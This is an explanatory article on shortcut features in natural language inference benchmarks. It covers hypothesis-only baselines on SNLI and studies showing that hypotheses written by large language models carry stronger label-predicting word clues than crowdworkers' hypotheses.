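# Shortcut features in language benchmark data written by large language models

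## What is a shortcut feature, and how is one found in a benchmark?

Researchers in natural language processing train and score their models on benchmarks, which are collections of examples with known answers. Paid crowdworkers wrote many of the best-known benchmarks. Researchers have recently also used large language models (LLMs) to write them because, as Proebsting and Poliak (2025) explain in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, LLMs are cheap, fast and always available.

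A *shortcut feature* is a surface property of an example that predicts its label without the reasoning the task is meant to test. For example, if writers who need a false sentence often use the word "sleeping", a program can learn to associate "sleeping" with "false" and score well without doing the task. A shortcut feature that comes from the way people or machines wrote or collected the examples, such as a writer's habitual word choice, is also an *annotation artifact*.

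The term "shortcut" is used throughout machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions change. In a toy experiment from the paper, a small neural network was trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network learned the positions rather than the shapes, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to chance when the shapes were moved. Not all shortcut features are annotation artifacts. For example, a classifier can often recognize cows by detecting grass because most cows in photographs stand on grass, a correlation that annotators did not introduce.

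### Natural language inference and the SNLI corpus

In language, the best-studied artifacts come from *natural language inference* (NLI), which older papers call recognising textual entailment. An NLI example has two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. The task is to decide whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (*entailment*), may be true (*neutral*) or cannot be true (*contradiction*).

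Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) reprint a typical case in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For entailment, a crowdworker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock", which follows from the presence of one woman and two men. The neutral hypothesis, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", adds a motive that the premise doesn't mention. For contradiction, the worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

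The example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Its premises were captions from Flickr30k, a collection of photo descriptions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw each caption without its photo and wrote three alternatives: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions included a sample answer for each request, which may have influenced what the workers wrote. The corpus contains 570,152 sentence pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as any earlier resource of its kind. The three labels are balanced because workers had to write all three alternatives for each caption.

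Bowman and colleagues tied each premise and hypothesis to the scene in a single photo, which mostly removed ambiguity about whether the two sentences described the same event. For example, a sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific contradicts one saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic if both concern the same boat, but not if they concern different boats. To check the labels, four more workers labelled each of about 57,000 pairs. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases, and the majority label matched the original writer's intention in 91%.

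SNLI was careful work by the usual standards, but its artifacts still went unnoticed during checking. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) explains that artifacts are visible only in aggregate, while human checkers look at one example at a time. "A man is sleeping" is a valid contradiction of "A man inspects a uniform", but a problem arises when thousands of contradictions mention sleep and hardly any entailments do. Gururangan and colleagues likewise attribute the fault to the distribution of the examples, not to errors in individual ones.

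### Why the hypothesis alone should give nothing away

A label in NLI describes a relation between two sentences, so one sentence should not be enough to predict it. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) illustrates this with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool". A premise with two boys swimming in the pool entails it, one with two women swimming there contradicts it, and one with two girls playing basketball is neutral. An SNLI worker, who had to assume that both sentences described the same photo, might have labeled the basketball pair a contradiction too.

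If hypotheses gave no information about their labels, then p(l|h), the probability of label l given hypothesis h, would be one third for every h. A classifier given only the hypothesis could then do no better than the *majority-class baseline*, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. SNLI's test set has 3,368 entailments, 3,219 neutral pairs and 3,237 contradictions, so always guessing "entailment" scores 34.3%.

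The argument's one weakness is world knowledge. "Paris is the capital of France" is true under any sensible premise, so a classifier can label it an entailment without exploiting writing habits. Captions of holiday photos and street scenes contain few such sentences, so the expectation of about one third is reasonable for SNLI.

To test it, researchers train a *hypothesis-only classifier*. The general method, set out by Feng and colleagues, is to choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch on the cut-down training set, and measure its accuracy on the cut-down test set. The model must be new because hiding the premises from one that has already learned to use them would measure how well it performs with missing input. A new model can learn only from the hypotheses, so if it beats the baseline, the hypotheses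 must contain something that predicts the labels.

### The findings of 2018

Three groups ran this test on SNLI at about the same time, with similar results. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly. They repeated the test on MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 examples from ten genres of written and spoken English, introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). fastText reached 53.9% on genres it had trained on and 52.3% on new ones, compared with baselines of about 35%. Tsuchiya got 63.3% on SNLI with an even simpler classifier.

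In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) took a commonly used neural model for NLI, removed the half that encodes the premise, and trained the rest on ten datasets.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Majority class (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | crowdworkers wrote them | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI (development set, familiar genres) | crowdworkers wrote them | 35.5 | 55.5 |
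| SciTail | science questions and answers, turned into statements | 60.0 | 66.6 |
| JOCI | automatic generation, human labels | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| SICK | rules applied to existing sentences, human labels | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | simplified photo captions, human labels | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | one adjective added or removed, human labels | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SPR | templates over an older dataset | 65.4 | 86.6 |
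| FN+ | automatic paraphrase of single words | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| DPR | pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The classifier beat the majority class on six of the ten datasets. Its largest relative gains by far were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two corpora whose hypotheses people wrote to fit a given label, and on SNLI its accuracy was double the majority-class baseline. Poliak and colleagues do not conclude from this that asking people to write to a label causes the shortcuts, because the other two groups of datasets show no clear pattern. The classifier beat the majority class by a wide margin on some of the automatically constructed datasets and not at all on others.

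### What the crowdworkers were doing

Gururangan et al. and Poliak et al. then looked for the words that explained these scores and found that the sentences under each label had their own style.

For entailment, workers used more general words than the caption did, which is an easy way to write a sentence that is certain to be true. They wrote "animal" where the caption had a dog, "instrument" where it had a guitar and "outdoors" where it had a beach. They also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", as in the loading-dock example, and referred to men and women as people.

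A neutral hypothesis needs a detail that is plausible but absent from the caption. Workers added an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", a superlative such as "favorite" or "first", a reason, or a purpose. In the example of the woman selling bamboo sticks, the added purpose is "to provide for her family".

Contradictions often use either plain negation, with words such as "nobody", "no" and "never", or an activity that rules out whatever the caption describes. People in Flickr photos are usually doing something they couldn't do asleep, so "sleeping" contradicts almost any caption. Three of the ten words that Poliak and colleagues list for contradiction in SNLI are about sleep. Cats are also common, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

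Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues found that neutral hypotheses had a median length of nine words, whereas 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses just by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words already in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

None of this is laziness in any interesting sense. The workers had three sentences to write for each caption and no reason to look for unusual ones. But collecting more sentences from the same people would not have diluted the pattern, and Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a small model of why. Imagine a task with two labels, and a writer who draws sentences from an unbiased pool in which every word is equally common under both. Whenever a certain word turns up with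 the "wrong" label, the writer throws the sentence away with probability r and draws again. For each sentence that keeps the word with the "right" label, only 1 − r survive with the wrong one, so the probability of the right label given the word is

1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The formula gives one half when r = 0, as it should, and 0.8 when r = 0.75. The result does not depend on the size of the dataset, and a larger dataset only makes the imbalance easier to learn. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a description of the patterns that biased writing leaves in the data, not of how people write sentences.

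### Give-away words

Poliak and colleagues measure the link between a word w and a label l with a simple conditional probability:

p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w).

The score p(l|w) is the number of times w occurs in hypotheses with label l, divided by the number of times it occurs in all hypotheses. A word that is equally common under every label scores about one third for each. A *give-away word* is one whose presence makes a single label very likely, and Proebsting and Poliak use a threshold of 0.8. In the part of SNLI that they analysed, "sleeping" occurs 1,747 times and has a p(contradiction|w) of 0.84, so roughly 1,470 of those occurrences are in contradictions. "Nobody" scores 0.93 for contradiction, "tall" 0.85 and "vacation" 0.94 for neutral, and "Humans" 0.95 for entailment.

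Rare words can easily get high scores by chance. A word that occurs only once has a p(l|w) of 1 for some label, whatever the word means. Poliak and colleagues therefore ignore words with fewer than five occurrences and rank the rest by frequency. Five occurrences is still few. Their list for entailment includes "opposing", which has that label in all five of its occurrences. A word unrelated to the labels would have a 1 in 243 chance of doing the same for a given label, and SNLI has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, so some may score this high by chance.

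Gardner and colleagues replace such cut-offs with a statistical test. For a word that occurs n times they compute

z = (p(l|w) − 1/3) / √((1/3 × 2/3) / n),

which grows with the strength of the tilt and also with the number of occurrences. On the figures above, "sleeping" gets a z of about 45 and "opposing" about 3. They correct for having tested some 28,000 words at once, which puts the bar near 5, and "opposing" fails. The test also turns up words that nobody would think of as clues. The two highest z-scores for neutral belong to "for" and "to", presumably because purposes need them, and "there" comes top for entailment. These words fall short of 0.8, but they are everywhere. A list of give-away words therefore shows the crudest clues and leaves out a good many milder ones.

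How much a give-away word helps a classifier also depends on its *coverage*, the share of a label's examples that contain it. Coverage is low in SNLI. Of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most typical of contradiction, the most common appears in just 3.2% of contradictions. The crowd workers had many habits, each fairly rare, so a classifier has to combine evidence from many of them to get near 67% accuracy.

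### Naive Bayes, worked by hand

*Naive Bayes* is about the simplest classifier that does this pooling, and it is the one that Tsuchiya used. For a hypothesis with the words w₁ to wₙ, it chooses the label l that maximises

p(l) × p(w₁|l) × p(w₂|l) × … × p(wₙ|l).

Here p(l) is the share of training examples with label l, and p(w|l) is the share of all the words under that label that are w. This differs from p(l|w), which is the probability of the label given the word. The method is "naive" because it multiplies the words' probabilities as if, once the label is fixed, each word occurred independently of the others. Words in real sentences are not independent in this way, since "swimming" makes "pool" more likely under every label.

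The example below uses the hypothesis "Some people are sleeping" and a hypothetical training set in which the three labels are equally common and the hypotheses under each label total 10,000 words. The counts are invented.

| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| people | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| are | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| sleeping | 5 | 10 | 85 |

Dividing each count by 10,000 gives p(w|l), and p(l) is one third throughout. The scores are then:

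- Entailment: 1/3 × 0.006 × 0.03 × 0.04 × 0.0005 = 1.2 billionths
- Neutral: 1/3 × 0.003 × 0.02 × 0.04 × 0.001 = 0.8 billionths
- Contradiction: 1/3 × 0.003 × 0.02 × 0.04 × 0.0085 = 6.8 billionths

Contradiction wins, with 6.8 parts out of 8.8, or 77%. "Some" and "people" between them favour entailment over contradiction by three to one. "Are" is equally common under all three labels and changes nothing. Then "sleeping" favours contradiction over entailment by seventeen to one and settles the matter. It is also the only give-away word in the sentence, since 85 of its 100 occurrences are in contradictions. (In practice one adds a small constant to every count. Otherwise a single word that never occurred under a label would multiply that label's score by zero.)

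This procedure uses neither the premise nor word order, yet Tsuchiya's version labelled 6,219 of SNLI's 9,824 test hypotheses correctly. In Proebsting and Poliak's comparison, naive Bayes reached 64% on SNLI hypotheses, and BERT, a pretrained neural network that does use word order, reached only 72%. Individual words therefore seem to carry most of the information a hypothesis gives about its label.

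### What the test establishes

Accuracy well above the baseline proves that the data contains a usable clue, but researchers have to examine the examples to identify it. The clue is not always a give-away word. In FN+, a dataset made by automatic paraphrase, Poliak and colleagues found few telling words but many grammatical errors, which the paraphrasing had introduced more often into hypotheses that were not entailed. In samples of the hypotheses that their classifier had labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, against 20% of the others. In SPR, many hypotheses say that something was sentient, and the classifier correctly labelled this as true of experts and false of a campaign. That looks more like knowledge of the world than an artifact, but it still means that the premise is unnecessary.

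A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a hypothesis-only classifier scores at the baseline. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI in which every hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is the word "Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction". No hypothesis-only classifier can beat chance on it, yet a model given both sentences can solve it by copying the premise. They found a milder case in the real SNLI, where adding the last noun of the premise to a hypothesis-only classifier's input raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although a human reader would learn almost nothing from that noun. SICK, one of the datasets on which a hypothesis-only classifier scored at the baseline in 2018, also has a shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2014 work in which the overlap between the two sentences was highly predictive of the label, and a classifier without the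 premise cannot measure overlap.

The test also doesn't involve the models that people use for NLI, which receive both sentences. Whether those models rely on the clue is a separate question, as Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

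## What happened when LLMs were given the crowdworkers' instructions?

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave LLMs the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. They then ran a hypothesis-only test, training classifiers on the LLMs' hypotheses without the premises. BERT reached between 86% and 96% accuracy on these hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI's.

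The preprint appeared in October 2024. A longer version, published in January 2025 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, added a study of social stereotypes. Proebsting and Poliak found in that study that sentences written by LLMs contained similar gender stereotypes to those written by crowdworkers.

SNLI suits the comparison partly because its workers wrote in or before 2015, when they had no LLMs to use. More recent crowdsourced text is a less reliable sample of human writing. Proebsting and Poliak cite a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers hired for a summarisation task had probably used an LLM.

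### The set-up

Proebsting and Poliak chose four models from different companies: OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama-2 70b Chat, Mistral AI's Mistral 7b Instruct and Google's PaLM 2 for Chat. They also wanted to include models with public training data, so they could check whether it contained SNLI. They tried three (OLMo-7B-Instruct, Dolly v2 and GPT-J), but none wrote accurate entailed hypotheses in early trials.

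Each prompt contained one caption and instructions to write all three hypotheses at once. Its first four paragraphs, including the sample answers, matched the Mechanical Turk workers' instructions word for word. The rest specified an answer in JSON, a format that programs can read, and showed what one looks like.

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one. Proebsting and Poliak set the *temperature* to 0.75, so the program raises each probability to the power 1/0.75 and rescales the results to add up to 1. A token that was three times as likely as another becomes about 4.3 times as likely. They set *top-p* to 0.9, so the program draws only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. Both settings make unusual words rarer. Proebsting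 and Poliak chose them to balance variety against reproducibility.

To save money, they used a third of the premises in SNLI's training set, plus those in its development set for evaluation. Each resulting dataset has 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on a filtered portion of SNLI.

One of the captions was "Two women are hiking in the wilderness." For entailment, an SNLI worker had written "There are two women outdoors", and GPT-4 wrote "People are outdoors." For contradiction, the worker put the women in a living room, Mistral had them shopping for clothes, Llama replaced them with a couple having a picnic, and GPT-4 wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool." All of these hypotheses fit their labels. On average, the LLMs' hypotheses were longer than the workers' (9.1 to 9.4 tokens against 8.1), except for PaLM 2's, which were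 slightly shorter.

### Were the labels right?

An LLM might fail at the task, for instance by writing a "definitely false" caption that could well be true. Proebsting and Poliak therefore took 100 premises, judged the 300 resulting pairs from each dataset by hand, and counted how often their judgments matched the labels.

| Writer | Entailment (%) | Neutral (%) | Contradiction (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
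| SNLI workers | 87 | 95 | 96 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 94.3 |
| Llama-2 70b Chat | 73 | 98 | 98 | 89.7 |
| Mistral 7b Instruct | 70 | 91 | 90 | 83.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 62 | 90 | 79 | 77.0 |

Proebsting and Poliak dropped PaLM 2 because it fell below 80%. GPT-4 had 283 good pairs and the crowd had 278, a difference well within the noise for a sample this small, so the two are best treated as equal. The SNLI figure is also close to the 91% that Bowman and colleagues got in their own, much larger check, which suggests that Proebsting and Poliak were neither unusually strict nor lenient.

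The LLMs and the crowdworkers were all least accurate when writing entailed sentences. Llama and Mistral got more than a quarter of theirs wrong. Entailed sentences are probably harder to write because a single unsupported detail makes them wrong, whereas neutral sentences need unsupported details.

### Did the LLMs copy SNLI?

SNLI has been free to download since 2015, so the LLMs' training data may have included it. If the LLMs had simply reproduced its examples, copying alone would explain why their datasets contained the crowdworkers' artifacts.

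Proebsting and Poliak checked for this with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of different words two sentences share divided by the number of different words that appear in either. It ranges from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical sets of words. For the hiking caption, the worker's "There are two women outdoors" and Llama's "There are people outdoors" share three words out of six, which gives 0.5. The average similarity between each LLM hypothesis and the SNLI hypothesis for the same premise and label was 0.19 for Llama, 0.20 for GPT-4, 0.22 for Mistral and 0.25 for PaLM 2.

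These scores are low enough to rule out wholesale verbatim copying. Two captions about the same photo will share some words anyway. For example, the worker's living-room sentence and GPT-4's swimming-pool sentence score 0.36, although their content is quite different.

Paraphrase is harder to exclude, because "A pair of females outside" would score 0 against "There are two women outdoors" despite meaning the same thing. When reviewers of the paper raised this point, Proebsting and Poliak answered that they had read through thousands of examples and found that the LLMs' sentences differed from SNLI's in content as well as wording. That addresses the copying of single sentences, but an LLM could also have picked up the crowd's general habits from SNLI without copying any sentence, and neither the word counts nor the reading would detect this. The models with public training data might have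 helped here, but they could not do the task.

### Accuracy without the premise

Proebsting and Poliak trained two kinds of hypothesis-only classifier on each dataset. The first was naive Bayes with single words as its only features. The second was a standard version of BERT with an added output layer for the three labels, trained for one pass through the data. They did not tune either classifier, since they only wanted to see whether one could do well without the premise. Better training might raise the accuracies.

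The table gives the share of evaluation hypotheses that each classifier labelled correctly when its training data came from the same writer as those hypotheses. Guessing would score about 0.33.

| Writer of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7b Instruct | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Llama-2 70b Chat | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

With 6,525 evaluation pairs, these figures would vary by chance by only about half a percentage point either way. BERT mislabels 28 of every 100 hypotheses from SNLI, compared with 4 of every 100 from GPT-4.

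Even naive Bayes does better on each of the three LLM datasets than BERT does on SNLI. Without seeing the premise, it also beats the 78.2% that Bowman and colleagues' 2015 feature-based classifier got on SNLI using both sentences. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a classifier would need to do little inference to get a respectable score on the LLMs' versions.

The subjects of the photos can't explain the difference between the LLMs' and the workers' results, because both wrote about captions from the same collection. Nor did SNLI's classifiers have too few examples, since naive Bayes was about as accurate on this portion of SNLI as Tsuchiya's classifier was on the full corpus. The LLMs' extra token per sentence gives a classifier slightly more information, but length doesn't explain the differences among the LLMs. Naive Bayes scored 12 points higher on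 GPT-4's sentences than on Mistral's, although their average lengths were almost the same.

### Could wrong labels explain the gap?

A more serious rival explanation is label noise. Systematic mistakes in the labels could explain a classifier's high accuracy, although random ones would lower it. Suppose an LLM ignored the caption and answered every request for a false sentence with "Someone is swimming." A classifier would learn to associate swimming with contradiction, and it would be marked right even where the caption described a swimmer and the label was therefore wrong.

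Mistral's dataset could have some of this problem, since one in ten of its contradictions failed the hand check. GPT-4's dataset could not have much of it, because all 100 of its sampled contradictions were correct, which makes a true error rate above about 3% unlikely. Its labels overall were about as accurate as SNLI's.

The hand check also allows a worst-case estimate of BERT's accuracy on correctly labelled pairs. About 94.3% of GPT-4's pairs have a correct label, and BERT gets 4% of all the pairs wrong. Even if all those errors fell on correctly labelled pairs, BERT would still get about 96% of the correctly labelled pairs right (90.3 out of every 94.3).

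For SNLI, the opposite assumption is that every bad label produced an error. BERT gets 28 of 100 pairs wrong, and about 7.3 have a bad label, so 20.7 errors would remain among the 92.7 correctly labelled pairs, an accuracy of 78%. Even under the assumptions least favourable to the finding, then, BERT is at least 96% accurate on GPT-4's correctly labelled pairs and at most 78% accurate on SNLI's. The same worst case gives at least 90% for Llama and 83% for Mistral. These bounds depend on samples of 300, so they could be off by a few points, which matters for Mistral but doesn't change the result for GPT-4.

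Classification accuracy rises with label quality, from Mistral through Llama to GPT-4, which also suggests that bad labels are not creating the clues. If they were, the dataset with the most bad labels should be the easiest to classify. Three models are too few to establish a rule, though, and they differ in many other ways.

A difference in labelling may lower the classifier's accuracy on SNLI but not on the LLM datasets. The standard labels in SNLI's development set are majority votes, which differed from the writer's label in about 7% of the pairs that Bowman and colleagues checked. The LLM pairs keep whatever label the prompt asked for. A classifier that has learned writers' habits predicts the label the writer intended, so it may be marked wrong where the majority chose another. This effect could hardly exceed 7 points, and the gap between SNLI and GPT-4 is 24 points.

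### Where the comparison is uneven

The clues in the LLMs' sentences therefore seem to be real. It is less clear how much they are due to the LLMs themselves, because the LLMs and the crowdworkers worked under different conditions.

The largest difference is the number of writers. SNLI's roughly 2,500 workers wrote about 230 pairs each, while each LLM wrote 133,629 training pairs by itself. Any single writer has habits, and mixing thousands of writers makes each one's habits less noticeable. If one person had written 133,629 pairs, a classifier might have done far better than 72% on those too. Proebsting and Poliak had no such corpus to compare with, and they list the mismatch among their limitations. It may not matter much to somebody building a dataset, since replacing a crowd with one LLM replaces many writers with one in practice, but it matters more for any claim that LLMs are inherently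 more formulaic than people.

The workers also received help that the LLMs did not. Their form had a field for reporting problems and a link to a page of frequently asked questions, which Bowman and colleagues extended as the work went on. The page gave advice on the length and complexity of sentences and warned against using the same sentence for many captions, which a few workers had done. The LLMs could not ask questions, and their prompt did not include the page. Adding the warning would probably have achieved little, because the prompt did not show an LLM what it had already written. GPT-4 could not see, for example, that it had already written contradictions with "swimming in a pool", a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in its training set.

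Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt, so their experiment doesn't measure how much the clues depend on the prompt's wording. Small changes in wording can alter an LLM's answers considerably, and a different prompt might have produced stronger or weaker clues.

They also deliberately analysed the LLMs' output unfiltered, since some published datasets use it that way. Most projects, however, add some quality control, such as having people review the examples or a program discard suspicious ones. The accuracies therefore describe the raw output, and a finished dataset might be less predictable, depending on what was checked. Checking whether each label is correct would have removed about 6% of GPT-4's pairs and, by the calculation above, left the rest as predictable as before.

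Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, found a similar gap between correct and useful data on harder tasks. They used a GPT-4 Turbo model from April 2024 to recreate parts of two reading-comprehension datasets: CondaQA, which tests reasoning about negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. The crowdworkers' instructions did not reliably produce even valid questions. The researchers revised the prompts several times, had the model write eight questions per passage, and kept the first that passed a set of filters. With these changes, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid.

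Gill and colleagues also had the model edit passages and questions to test specific skills. NLP researchers who compared these edits with human ones generally preferred the model's because they followed the guidelines better. Yet LLMs scored higher on the generated versions of the benchmarks than on the human ones, so a benchmark can pass a careful validity check and still be too easy. Shortcuts are one possible reason for the higher scores, but Gill and colleagues didn't test whether a model could answer with part of the input missing. The generated edits may just have been simpler.

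### Newer models

All the models in Proebsting and Poliak's experiment date from 2023, and LLMs have improved a lot since. A better model might write more varied hypotheses, or it might use a safe formula more consistently. The ranking from Mistral to GPT-4 suggests the latter, but three models are weak evidence of a trend.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have fully repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. That would require generating tens of thousands of hypotheses with one newer model, then training and testing a classifier on them.

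The closest experiment is a small part of *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), which investigates why LLMs still do fairly well on MultiNLI when all the nouns are deleted. To rule out the possibility that the LLMs remembered the examples, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created new ones. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick each write hypotheses for half of them, one per label. One set of prompts used MultiNLI's instructions for crowdworkers and examples from its training set. Another included instructions to avoid the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions.

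Fourteen volunteers then labelled the pairs without seeing the intended labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept the pairs on which the volunteers' labels matched the intended label and nobody had reported a problem. This left 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style and 148 written to avoid the clues.

A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI's training hypotheses scored 54.3% on MultiNLI, 65.5% on the new pairs in MultiNLI's style and 41.9% on the pairs written to avoid clues. So GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, given the crowdworkers' instructions and examples, wrote hypotheses that were easier to label from the clues in MultiNLI than the crowdworkers' own hypotheses were. Of the models' contradictions in MultiNLI's style, 39% contained a negation word.

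The result fits the earlier experiment, in which classifiers trained on SNLI did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's. But 65.5% is 110 of 168 pairs, and a sample that small is compatible with a true figure from about 58% to 73%. The filtering may also have favoured clear-cut pairs. Most pairs had only one volunteer's label, and dropping every disagreement removes borderline cases, which might also be the hardest to guess. The models could also have imitated the MultiNLI examples in their prompts.

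More importantly, the classifier was trained only on human writing, so it can detect the crowdworkers' clues in the LLMs' sentences but not habits peculiar to GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick. The 65.5% is therefore not comparable with the 96% for GPT-4, which came from a classifier trained on over a hundred thousand of GPT-4's own hypotheses.

Other recent datasets come with their own hypothesis-only checks, and the results look much more reassuring. *SEA-NLI* (2026) presents a benchmark on Southeast Asian culture with LLM-written hypotheses and tests two 27-billion-parameter models on the hypotheses alone. The models scored between 21% and 29% on F1, which combines the share of a label's examples a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. The paper takes scores below 33.3% as evidence that the data is robust against simple artifacts.

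That conclusion is too strong if, as appears, nobody trained the two models on the dataset's hypotheses first. A model that has never seen the labels can't have learned which habits go with them. It may also answer "neutral" nearly every time, which is a sensible response to a missing premise. With three equally common labels, always answering "neutral" gives an average F1 of about 17%, so one would expect a model that mostly does this to score in the twenties, whether or not the hypotheses contain clues.

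*Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), which introduces a Hebrew NLI benchmark, reports a more informative check, in which classifiers were trained on the hypotheses alone. On four of the benchmark's five sources, these classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common label. But an LLM rewrote only some of the hypotheses. Others came from existing annotations or from editing rules, and the developers had already thrown out six rules because a hypothesis-only classifier could recognise the contradictions they produced.

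## How few words are enough to predict the label?

Naive Bayes labelled 92% of GPT-4's hypotheses correctly when it could use every word in them, but very few words are enough to do much better than chance. Proebsting and Poliak repeated the test with classifiers limited to between 1 and 50 words. With ten words, the classifiers for all three LLMs passed 60% accuracy, while the one for SNLI barely beat the majority-class baseline.

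### Choosing the words

To choose the words, Proebsting and Poliak ran a *chi-squared test* on every word in each training set. The test compares how often a word occurs under each label with how often it would occur there if it had nothing to do with the labels. With three equally common labels, an unrelated word should have about a third of its uses under each. The score adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

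χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

"Swimming" occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's training hypotheses, so its expected count is 5,427 per label. Its p(contradiction|w) is 0.92, so about 14,979 of those uses are in contradictions. If the other 1,302 are split evenly between entailment and neutral, the score's three terms are about 16,800, 4,200 and 4,200, and they add up to about 25,000. "Sleeping", the most frequent give-away word in SNLI, has 1,747 uses and a probability of 0.84, and scores about 2,000.

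Proebsting and Poliak then kept the n words with the highest scores, trained a naive Bayes classifier on only those words, and measured its accuracy on the evaluation hypotheses from the same writer. The classifier is case-sensitive, so "There" and "there" are different words.

If a hypothesis contains none of the n words, naive Bayes can use only p(l), which is about one third for every label, so it is practically guessing. Ten words can therefore produce a high score only if many hypotheses contain at least one of them. Suppose the classifier is right a third of the time when it guesses and 90% of the time when the hypothesis contains at least one of the ten words. It would then reach 60% overall only if at least 47% of the hypotheses contained one of those words.

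Proebsting and Poliak also tested the 50-word classifiers on hypotheses from the other writers. Those trained on one LLM's hypotheses beat random guessing on the other LLMs', so some of the most informative words must help predict the label for more than one LLM. The 50-word classifier trained on SNLI did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's own, as the classifiers that used all the words had done.

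### What a single word is worth

The word counts that Proebsting and Poliak publish make it possible to work out roughly how much one word contributes. Take a rule that predicts label l whenever a hypothesis contains the word w, and otherwise always predicts the same default label d. Predicting d every time would be right for a third of the pairs. The rule departs from that only where w occurs, gaining a correct answer if the true label is l and losing one if it is d. So the change in accuracy is

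(count(w, l) − count(w, d)) / N,

where N is the number of pairs.

Using "swimming" raises accuracy by (14,979 − 651) / 133,629, or 10.7 percentage points, from 33% to about 44%. Using "sleeping" raises it by (1,467 − 140) / 133,629, or 1 point, to about 34%.

The table gives the same calculation for several other words. It assumes that each label has 44,543 training hypotheses, that no hypothesis contains the word twice, and that uses outside the predicted label are split evenly between the other two. The accuracies are for the training data, but a rule this simple should be about as accurate on new hypotheses from the same writer.

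| Writer | Word | Predicted label | Uses | p(l\|w) | Coverage (%) | Accuracy of one-word rule (%) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | sleeping | contradiction | 1,747 | 0.84 | 3 | 34 | 2,000 |
| SNLI workers | Nobody | contradiction | 592 | 0.93 | 1 | 34 | 950 |
| Llama-2 70b Chat | Someone | neutral | 4,092 | 1.00 | 9 | 36 | 8,200 |
| Llama-2 70b Chat | person | entailment | 22,264 | 0.81 | 40 | 45 | 23,000 |
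| GPT-4 | swimming | contradiction | 16,281 | 0.92 | 34 | 44 | 25,000 |
| Mistral 7b Instruct | There | entailment | 16,707 | 0.99 | 37 | 46 | 32,000 |
| Mistral 7b Instruct | The | contradiction | 38,491 | 0.81 | 70 | 54 | 39,000 |

Accuracy tracks how often a word appears much more closely than how reliably it predicts a label. In Llama's data, "someone" almost always indicates a neutral hypothesis, but it adds only 3 points of accuracy because fewer than a tenth of neutral hypotheses contain it. "Person" adds 12 points, even though it predicts the wrong label about one time in five.

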